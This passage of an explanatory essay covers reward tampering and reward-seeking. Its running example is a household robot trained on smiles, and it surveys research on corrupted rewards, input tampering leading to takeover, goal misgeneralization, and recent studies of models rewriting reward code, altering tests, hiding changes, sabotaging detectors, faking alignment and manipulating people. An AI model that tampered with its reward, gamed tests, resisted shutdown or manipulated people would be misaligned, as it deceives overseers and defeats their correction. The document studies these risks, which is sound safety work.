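Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable single outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D grows as the threshold rises above the value an agent would produce by maximising a reward unrelated to human preferences. Dividing by a reflects the need for contingency plans, because the reward function has to identify many safe outcomes if any given one is usually out of reach.

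With a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.01 for the unrelated reward, D is about 2.3 bits. If a is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. If a is one in 10¹⁵, the minimum is about 290 terabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that realistic cases require far more information. For an agent that maintains a company's software, describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and a contingency plan might include millions or billions of outcomes.

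Their main theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is false for people. Someone who learns that burning down one kitchen is bad does not need a separate lesson for every other kitchen. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still gives no information about the others. The bound is therefore a good argument against relying on a short list of rules, but a weaker one against a recogniser that has learned from an enormous range of human writing.

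They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under mild conditions, even a little information about human preferences is enough for some reward function to improve on the starting point, provided the agent optimises it weakly enough.

### How likely is the worst case?

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, and they describe the spike in their continuous proof as "not particularly natural". Estimating how often training produces such a proxy would require knowing which value functions training favours.

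In the railway example, suppose a learner has seen the first three outcomes but never a crash. Turning train 2 lowers the value by 0.2 and turning train 1 lowers it by 0.5, so a learner that simply adds the two losses would predict a value of 0.2 for turning both, which causes the crash. The true value is 0, but the learner still ranks the crash last, so an agent with this error would send both trains straight at any level of optimisation.

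Errors in a smile detector are less arbitrary than the one in the railway table. No adversary has to place them where they do the most damage, because a robot seeking reward already has a reason to find ways to trigger the detector, such as the photograph or flattery.

Finding such an error need not lead to the worst possible world. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* argues that the worst case is what a capable, malicious agent would bring about, and that a misaligned agent is more likely to be indifferent. It proposes two other reference points: the value of having no agent, and the much lower value of a world whose course is unrelated to human preferences. A robot that breaks a vase does slightly worse than no agent, while a catastrophe undoes what people have built and lowers the world's value much of the way to the second point. By this standard, a household robot that only stared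 at a photograph would be useless but not catastrophic.

Real systems also optimise by only a finite amount. In the railway example, an agent that stopped at k = 9 would be clearly better than no agent. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of actions. Neth notes that the theorems about omitted attributes describe only the long run and give no rate of decline. But he observes that stopping in time requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, which is hard when effects are delayed or nobody can measure them.

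Occasional careful checks, such as interviewing the robot's owner every month, could catch a gradual decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured, but they would help less with an abrupt one. Skalse and colleagues describe two earlier sets of experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, while the proxy kept rising.

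## Would an agent take control of the signal instead of earning it?

A capable robot can find errors already in its reward function, and it can also create new ones by acting on the sensor, the program that computes the reward, or the person whose smiles it is supposed to earn.

### The rats and the lever

In 1954, the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would press a lever to send a weak electric current into certain parts of their own brains. One rat pressed it more than 7,500 times in 12 hours. In later experiments by other researchers, some rats that had only a short time each day to eat spent that time pressing the lever and starved. Experiments like these gave reward tampering its older name, wireheading.

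The rats got the signal by pressing a lever, without the food or safety that normally comes with it. They did not plan this, since the experimenters had implanted the electrodes and built the lever. The theory of reward tampering is mostly about agents that could work out where their reward comes from and find their own way to control it.

### An agent inside its own environment

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on a screen and affects only through a controller. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and is made of the same kind of parts as everything else in it. Much of the theory of rational agents describes agents like Alexei, but a household robot is in Emmy's position. Its smile points depend on a lens, a cable, a chip and a person, all in the same house as the robot.

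In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and the world and changes what the agent observes in any way the agent chooses. They argued that a reward-maximising agent would set the box to show it the highest reward. An agent built to predict its observations would also use the box, because the box could make them easy to predict. Only an agent that sought knowledge would leave the box alone, since the box would hide the world from it.

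Daniel Dewey reached a similar conclusion about reward maximisers in the same year. An agent that maximises reward would alter its environment to get more of it, whether or not this served any human goal the designers had attached to the reward.

Deluding itself can leave an agent without information it needs. If a robot tapes a photograph over its only camera, it can't see its owner coming to peel the photograph off. Everitt and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if the agent and the reward function use different sensors. A robot with a separate camera for detecting smiles could cover that one and still watch for its owner with the other.

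### What an agent can learn from corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put sensor faults, program bugs and deliberate tampering into one mathematical framework. Each state s of the world has a true reward, and a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes:

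observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper uses a corruption function, C, to map the true reward to the reward the robot observes. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1, the maximum. Elsewhere, it may leave the reward unchanged.

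Their "no free lunch" theorem concerns regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best policy would have. It states that if an agent can't rule out any reward function or any kind of corruption, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

An example with invented readings shows why. Each day, the robot either helps its owner or stands in the shower, and it cannot tell which of two worlds it is in.

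| Choice | Observed reward | True reward in world A | True reward in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the owner | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Stand in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The readings are the same in both worlds, so the robot must behave the same way in both. If it helps on a fraction p of days, its average true reward is p in world A and 1 − p in world B. Its regret is therefore 1 − p in A and p in B, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. The robot minimizes its worst-case regret by splitting its days evenly, which gives a regret of 1/2, half that of the worst possible robot. The general proof likewise pairs every world with a mirror image in which the readings stay the same but each true reward r becomes 1 − r.

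As Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the result is unsurprising, because readings that could be corrupted in any way carry no information. Real designers know more than this about their sensors, and the second theorem is more worrying because it allows for such knowledge. It assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true rewards. In some cases the agent still loses an average of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the loss is 0.9 out of a possible 1.

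This result also applies to an agent that wants the true reward and treats the readings only as evidence of it. After exploring, such an agent settles on the state whose reading looks most promising. If it has no way to check its readings, that state may be corrupt.

Part of the difficulty is that an ordinary reinforcement learner finds out how rewarding a state is only by being in it. Suppose every true reward is 0 or 1, and the robot knows that at most one of two rooms corrupts its readings. It observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom. Three possibilities remain:

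- Both readings are correct.
- Both rooms are really worth 0, and the bathroom is corrupt.
- Both rooms are really worth 1, and the kitchen is corrupt.

Now suppose the robot can also receive reports about each room while standing in the other, and in both places it is told that the kitchen is worth 0 and the bathroom 1. These reports could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, so they must be right.

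This works for faults that depend on where the robot is, such as a wet sensor, but Everitt and colleagues note that it works less well when the reports come from a person whose judgement is faulty. If the robot has flattered its owner into approving of everything it does, her reports will be wrong wherever the robot is.

### Three targets for tampering

The later work on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent may have an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Designers want the robot to earn reward along this path:

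action → state of the house → reward

The diagrams reveal three other paths:

- **Reward function:** action → reward program → reward. The robot rewrites the program.
- **Feedback:** action → user's feedback → reward program → reward. The robot manipulates the user who trains the program, or stops them from correcting it.
- **Input:** action → link between the house and the camera image → reward. The robot tapes up a photograph.

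Not every action on the third path is tampering, because the robot also changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues count an action as tampering only if it changes the link beyond the range the designers intended. Identifying tampering therefore requires knowing what the designers intended, which a diagram alone doesn't show.

Tampering could increase an agent's reward, but what a real system does also depends on how its developers trained it. Everitt and colleagues doubt that locking away or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. They prefer designs that remove the incentive to tamper.

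### Judging plans by present goals

A common objection to the whole argument relies on one such design. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that an agent should evaluate possible futures with its current reward function. If the robot considers rewriting its program to award 1,000 points a minute, it would judge that change by its current program, which counts smiles. The rewrite would not produce any smiles, so the robot would see no gain in it. People would refuse a pill that made them enjoy murder for the same reason.

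Everitt and colleagues test the idea on a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change it directly by stepping on certain tiles. The best policy differs for three kinds of agent:

| How the agent plans | What it does |
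|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both, then collects both |
| Uses its present function and expects that a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores the effect of corrections | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

The objection is therefore right that an agent need not have a reason to rewrite its own reward function. But an agent that protects its present goals may also protect a mistake in them, which is a problem for Silver and Sutton's plan to let users correct the reward function. The agent that ignores corrections when planning does better here, though only under certain assumptions. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This would be false if, for example, people inspected the function before deciding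 whether to trust the agent, because the agent could then gain by changing it.

Judging plans by the present program also does nothing about the photograph, which still earns its 60 points an hour under that program.

### Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that this kind of input tampering could end in catastrophe. They start with a magic box that always correctly displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1, so there is no dispute about what to measure. A camera reads the display, and a computer passes the number to the agent as its reward.

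In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains that two models of the reward fit everything the agent has seen. In the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box. In the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera while the box displays 0.4. If the agent receives a reward of 1, the distal model is wrong. The photograph would be the same experiment for the household robot.

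The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen restates and assesses in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes weighing the costs and benefits of learning more.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended and against the physical reward process as an explanation.
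4. Experiments that distinguish the two are possible and cheap.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead the agent to test the camera and discover that the paper works, and the last two make that discovery dangerous. Anyone who sees the paper may remove it or switch the agent off, so an agent that wants high reward for a very long time has a reason to make interference impossible. It also has no natural stopping point, because raising its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 0.999999 to 0.9999999 is still an improvement. Cohen expects the agent to pursue such gains with energy that people need for growing food.

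The argument does not apply to every agent. Cohen thinks assumption 3 fails for an agent that has only played chess, because "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation of its reward than one involving Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records wins. Assumption 4 is doubtful for a short-sighted agent, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time it cares about. Confining an agent and its operator together might make assumption 5 false.

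Unlike the chess player, a household robot already needs to understand cameras, computers and people to do its job, so the physical explanation of its reward adds little complexity. That makes assumption 3 more plausible for the robot. It is less clear that experiments will stay low-risk, because the robot's owner might replace it after one odd incident, such as holding up a piece of paper.

In his essay, Cohen puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 39% or more, based on estimates he describes as biased towards optimism. But the figure also depends on guesses about things like which countries will pass laws against dangerous AI, so it reflects Cohen's general outlook more than the strength of the six assumptions.

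Cohen also criticises the remedies that Everitt and colleagues propose. He thinks an agent that plans with a known reward function would have no reason to model that function as something it could change, so rewriting it is largely a "phantom" problem. He sees control of the function's inputs as the serious danger. Both sides agree that no restriction on rewriting the program would remove the agent's incentive to tape up the photograph.

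### Changing the person

With the magic box, an agent that believed the distal model would do good, because the number on the box is always right. Smiles are not always an accurate measure of good. Even if the household robot were certain that only real smiles on a real face counted, it could get more of them by changing the person.

Hibbard later accepted that his own proposal had this problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015; first released in 2014), he quotes his 2001 plan and writes that it could lead machines to "alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". An illustration shows a machine that first earns reward by helping a man, then operates on his brain so that the reward arrives whether or not it helps him. Hibbard calls this another form of wireheading, with the electrode in the person instead of the machine. He credits Dewey, and also Hutter, who warned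 in 2005 that an advanced AI rewarded by humans might manipulate or threaten them.

Drugs, threats and surgery would produce smiles in different ways, so they call for different defences. A better recogniser might detect the fear in someone who smiles because of a threat. It would not help against drugs such as Yudkowsky's euphoride, because the happiness may be real. If the robot slowly reshaped someone's tastes, that person might be happy, sober and grateful, and would probably defend the robot if anyone tried to correct it.

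Changing the person can also soon bring more reward than helping her. Suppose helping produces 10 minutes of smiles an hour. The robot could spend 24 hours altering its owner, earning nothing meanwhile, after which she smiles for 50 minutes of every hour whatever happens. The robot gives up 240 points and then gains an extra 40 an hour, so it catches up six hours after it finishes. Over a 30-day month it collects 34,800 points, compared with 7,200 for helping.

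The causal diagrams are less useful when the robot can manipulate a person than when it can tamper with a camera or program. A designer can try to cut the path that runs from the robot's action through the reward program. But help and drugs both produce a smile by affecting the person, and cutting both paths would leave the robot with no reward for helping. The designer would have to separate changes in the person's life from changes in what makes the person smile, and ordinary kindness often causes both. For example, teaching someone to enjoy opera changes what they smile at, but few people would call it tampering.

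The robot could also take control of the signal without performing surgery. Hibbard imagines a company called Omniscience that supplies everyone with a talking electronic companion run by one central AI. From billions of conversations, the AI learns who influences whom and how ideas spread, and its model of society becomes too complex for its makers to understand or to add detailed safeguards to. Hibbard's fictional chief executive tells it to maximise profits. If it maximised smiles instead, it could promote whatever beliefs made people easiest to please, or lower their expectations until very little satisfied them. Hibbard also considers an AI that leaves everyone now alive unaltered but creates a larger number of new humans whose values are easier to satisfy.

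Hibbard's remedy is to have the machine judge possible futures by the values people hold now, before it can change those values.

### Does the agent care about the reading?

All these arguments describe an agent that chooses its actions to raise its reward. Turner and others object that training need not produce such an agent. Training uses reward to adjust a network, and the result may be a robot that wants to help its owner and has no interest in the reward itself, much as most people who learn about Olds and Milner's rats do not want an electrode in their own brains.

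Cohen answers on the podcast Hear This Idea with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out in the first few attempts what raises the score, so it must treat the score as evidence about its goal. This is a good argument that very general agents need the ability to pursue an unfamiliar reward deliberately. It doesn't show that a robot working in a kitchen, where it already knows what to do, would use that ability to tamper with its own camera. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained systems actually pursue reward.

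However, language models have already tampered with their scoring. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues found that a model that had learned milder forms of gaming sometimes rewrote its own reward program without being trained to do so. It did this in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in a few of them it also hid the change. In 2025, the evaluation group METR reported that leading models sometimes altered tests or scoring programs instead of completing their tasks. By late 2026, testers were still catching new models cheating, at rates that varied widely between models.

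These systems tampered without being anywhere near capable of taking over the world. Cohen doubted that weaker agents would tamper, because people would notice and shut them down. But the threat of shutdown deters only an agent that values reward beyond its current task. A model trained to score well on one short task at a time loses nothing if someone later discovers that it altered the test.

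## Do trained agents pursue the reward, or something else?

When a model gets its reward by altering its tests, the behavior doesn't show which goal the model was pursuing. It may have been pursuing the score itself, or it may only have learned that programming tasks end when the tests pass. Condition 4, that the trained system pursues what its designers intended, holds only if training produces the intended goals.

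### What a reward changes

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a common family of reinforcement learning methods, called policy gradient methods, each adjustment follows a rule like this:

change in θ = α(R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

θ stands for the parameters, α is the step size, R is the reward and b is the usual reward. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely in situation s. The action therefore becomes more likely after a reward above b and less likely after a reward below b.

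Suppose the household robot has a single parameter, x. It brings tea with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) and otherwise tells a joke. x starts at 0, so the probability of tea is 0.5. The robot brings tea and earns 3 points instead of the usual 2. With α = 1, x rises by (3 − 2) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which raises the probability of tea to about 0.62.

This calculation is the same whatever the robot's reason for bringing tea. The training rule uses the reward, but the robot need not observe it or have any concept of it. In a large network, one action can result from many tendencies, such as going to the kitchen in the morning, bringing warm drinks to tired people, or doing whatever makes the camera register a smile. Training tends to strengthen the tendencies that led to the reward. If the robot never tries the photograph, the 60 points it would earn do not affect its parameters.

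### Turner's argument

de Font Reaulx, discussing what plays the role of reward in people, separates two demands on it: it must be simple enough to provide update signals, and it must also be something the agent basically values. A smile detector easily meets the first demand. Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that meeting the first gives no assurance of the second, and he put this as a slogan: reward is not the optimization target.

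In one of his examples, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts away some trash. Each press strengthens the thoughts guiding the robot at the time, which are about trash. Later the robot works out that the button controls its training. It doesn't already want to press the button, and it has a reason not to, since pressing it would train the robot to press it again and leave the trash on the floor.

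Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is always the only red object in the room, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for genetic fitness but did not produce animals whose aim is genetic fitness.

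Theorems also prove that certain algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward. Turner points out that the theorems' conditions fail in practice, because a real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

He concedes that an agent might press the button by accident early in training and learn to press it again. To prevent this, he proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do. That is harder with a robot trained on smiles, because its camera is always within its reach.

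### Why a system might seek reward anyway

Critics reply that a simple training rule can produce a network that does its own planning. If the network learns to work out what earns points in an unfamiliar setting, as Cohen's game-playing agent must, then it pursues reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to start early in training, before a system had any concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about rewards, and about AI systems that pursue them, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur from the start of reinforcement learning, which can strengthen them.

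Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. He says he would be proven wrong by a system that chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward, more than 70% of the time and in many contexts, and that also tries to influence the signal itself. A model that passes a test by writing the expected answers into its program does not qualify, because it has found an unintended solution without tampering with the scoring. Turner takes the rarity of tampering in Denison and colleagues' experiment as evidence for his view.

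### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and dodges monsters and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

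Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right, which was apparently easier.

The agent's learned value estimate was wrong in a different way from its policy. On 950 game images, the estimate was highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The experimenters then made the end wall permeable. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The policy had learned to move right, while the value estimate was tied to the wall, so it may be a mistake to expect a trained system to have a single goal.

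In a second game, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The reward had never distinguished colour from shape, so the preference for colour must have come from the network and the training method.

In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, which required keys. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes where keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. Similarly, a robot that learned groceries lead to smiles might keep stocking groceries no one needs.

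Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent far more likely to pursue it. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent using a different algorithm learned to pursue the coin after practising without reward information on the altered levels.

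These agents were small networks that saw only pictures of a game, so they almost certainly had no concept of being scored. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about systems that do have that concept.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Moving the coin corrects an agent that has learned to run right, because running right then loses points. It doesn't correct an agent that seeks the reward itself, because that agent will go wherever the points are. During training, such an agent can behave exactly like one that pursues its designers' goals.

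In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish models that pursue the reward from those that pursue something else. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader (the process that scores its outputs) rewards. Some of the models they studied showed clear signs of reward-seeking. One ignored a user's request for an odd number because a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

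To measure it, Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. For a second copy, they implied the reverse. If f is one of the two styles, the measure is:

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users do not) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader does not)

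A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The two preferences must conflict because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preference, models often inferred that everyone else shared it. A model that adopted the grader's style might then have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of a note in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the note or recognise it as a test.

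They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. The rivals to the grader were users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against every rival. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

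Another experiment concerned honesty rather than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed that tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues measured how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
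| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents that changed its behaviour were those describing the grader as rewarding honesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

Two checks suggest that the method measures something real. When Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a particular party, the method usually identified which one. It also picked out models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one feature, the average gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose only from 2 to 15.

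Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from Anthropic's models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs that the model was aware of a grader it never mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and it may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This negative result is hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

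None of this meets Turner's standard for proving him wrong. The late version of o3 broke its promise to finish the task, and it did not try to change its score. But a designer who relies on smiles still has reason to worry about the weaker finding, because a robot that is considerate only while it believes considerate behaviour earns points could stop being considerate when that belief changes.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

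Varied training corrected the CoinRun agent's behavior, but it may encourage reward-seeking. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* applies a toy model to reward-seeking and hypothesizes that it is more likely to emerge when training is more varied.

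A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a network chooses among strategies in proportion to their weights, and each training step multiplies by 1.01 the weight of every strategy that would have succeeded on that step's task. A narrow habit succeeds on only one kind of task. "Find out what the grader rewards and do it" succeeds on all of them, but starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. After 1,000 steps divided equally among N kinds of task, the odds of the general strategy against the habit for any one kind are:

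(1/1,000) × 1.01^(1,000 − 1,000/N)

The odds in favour of reward-seeking are still 1 to 1,000 with one kind of task, but rise to about 1 to 7 with two and almost 8 to 1 with ten.

Whether an agent learns to seek reward depends on how likely it was to do so initially, as well as on the variety. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, greater variety can make up for a lower initial probability of reward-seeking. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* likewise shows that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it tries first. A language model trained on text about graders is more likely to seek reward at the start of RL training than a CoinRun agent.

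But "help the person" is also a general strategy. In the simple model, the odds shift towards reward-seeking only on steps where the signal rewards something other than help. If that happens on 10% of steps, the odds shift by a factor of 1.01^100, or about 2.7, over 1,000 steps, and by a factor of about 21,000 over 10,000 steps. An imperfect signal that does little damage in a short training run can therefore do a great deal in a long one.

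A smile detector might make matters worse because it is so simple. A robot that always earns points for smiles has to learn what earns points only once, while a model with a different grader for each task has to work it out each time.

### When cheating spreads

A system can also learn something about what kind of agent it is from the behaviour that earns reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. One trick was to end the program early with a success code, so the tests appeared to have passed.

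The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that had earned it no reward. It cooperated with malicious people, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent.

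MacDiarmid and colleagues then changed the instructions for the training tasks to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but the broader misconduct fell by 75–90%. Cheating had probably strengthened a general tendency towards bad behaviour only when it went against instructions.

The same tricks earned reward under both sets of instructions, but the resulting models behaved very differently. This is unusually direct evidence that the reward function does not determine what a system learns. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training leaves motivations less settled than actions, which gives developers a chance to influence those motivations. But permissive instructions are only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues point to later work in which models trained with them still generalised badly.

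Some shortcuts are also hard to notice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes controlled experiments in which models learned to appear safe only in test-like situations or to manipulate an exposed score. Their normal performance sometimes stayed the same or improved.

Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a model's wider training. The model became more truthful and more open to correction, and improved on dozens of separate tests for problems such as deception and harmful advice. This gives some hope that rewarding kindness in some situations will produce kindness in others, but a model that had only become better at guessing what graders like could also have improved on many of these tests.

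### Telling three robots apart

Suppose three household robots are trained with the same reward function, which gives points when a detector registers a smile, and all three earn the same score. One tries to get a high reading from its smile detector. Another tries to make people smile, which only correlates with what the designers wanted. The third cares about its owner, as the designers intended. Because their scores are the same, a designer would have to test the robots in new situations to tell them apart.

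| Test | Seeks the reading | Seeks smiling faces | Cares about its owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph and tape are within reach, and nobody is watching | Tapes up the photograph | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Its owner has a suspicious mole, and hearing about it would upset her | Says nothing | Says nothing | Tells her |
| It comes to believe that the detector now rewards frowns | Causes frowns | Keeps causing smiles | Keeps helping |

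These predictions assume that the robots plan only a day or so ahead. If the robot that seeks smiling faces planned further ahead, it might send its owner to a doctor to protect years of future smiles.

Staged tests are unreliable if the robot recognises them. Højmark and colleagues found models that sided with users because they thought graders would reward that choice, and others that identified the grader's stated preference as a trap. Changing the robot's beliefs through training, as in the last row, makes it less likely to recognise a test but cannot rule it out. The results also apply only to situations like the ones tested, since a robot might act out of care for its owner when making breakfast but pursue points when doing the accounts.

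Other motives can produce the same answers. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who takes reward-seeking seriously should also consider similar motives that are about as plausible. For example, a robot might want something else and seek reward only to avoid being retrained. It would cause frowns in the last test, just like the robot that seeks the reading for its own sake. To tell the two apart, the designers would have to convince both robots that nobody would retrain them again, while leaving the smile detector switched on.

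## If human values grow from simple innate rewards, why not a machine's?

Training a robot on smiles would, at best, produce one that cares about its owner. The main reason to think this is possible is that people develop in roughly this way. A baby's brain starts with rewards for things like sweetness, warmth and a familiar face. Twenty years later, the same person may give up a weekend to help a stranger or lose sleep over an unfair verdict.

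The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, so it holds at most 750 megabytes, most of which has nothing to do with values. Recording even one bit about each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take more than 10,000 times as much space. Most of the detail in what a person knows and wants must therefore come from learning, guided by whatever simple rewards the genome can specify. Supporters of sensory rewards can argue that a designer who gave a machine equally simple rewards might get equally rich values.

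The idea that morality has simple roots is old. Darwin proposed that the moral sense arose from the parental and social instincts of mammals, as Narvaez (2014) recounts in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*. In a modern version, the psychologist Paul Gilbert argues in Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side* that parents evolved mechanisms for noticing an infant's distress and working out what to do about it, and that people later came to use these mechanisms for friends, allies and strangers.

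Innate rewards are also proxies. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) describes taste as a stand-in for natural selection, since an animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Human values therefore began much as the smile robot's would, with easily detected signals that only roughly tracked what mattered.

### How a crude detector can point to a rich concept

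A newly hatched chick follows a conspicuous moving object, normally its mother, and soon learns to recognise her. Biologists call this filial imprinting. In the 1980s, Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn found that chicks raised in the dark preferred a stuffed hen to a red box, and that the head and neck attracted them. A stuffed polecat, a predator of chickens, worked about as well as the hen. The chick's innate detector is evidently crude, but in a nest the thing with a head and neck is nearly always its mother. The detector keeps the chick near her while a separate learning process forms a detailed memory of what she looks like.

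Human babies may start in a similar way. In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues reported that babies about nine minutes old turned their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. In later experiments, newborns also preferred some patterns that looked nothing like faces but had more elements in the upper half. Their innate detector may be even simpler than a face template, yet they soon learn to tell their parents from strangers.

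The AI researcher Jacob Cannell built a general account of human values on cases like these in his 2022 essay *LOVE in a Simbox is All You Need*. In his account, an innate proxy only has to respond at the right moments often enough to pick out what an animal should care about from the many concepts its brain is learning anyway. The brain then attaches value to that concept, which is more accurate than the proxy. In the household robot, a smile detector would matter mainly early in training, when it would help locate the robot's own concept of a happy person. That concept would then replace the smile as the robot's goal.

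This is a much better proposal than rewarding a robot for smiles forever, but its success depends on the robot's surroundings. A chick that hatches next to a polecat will attach to the wrong animal, and a smile detector could likewise attach a robot to people who only look happy. Cannell suggests testing such designs in simulated worlds before release, which would at least reveal some of the wrong attachments.

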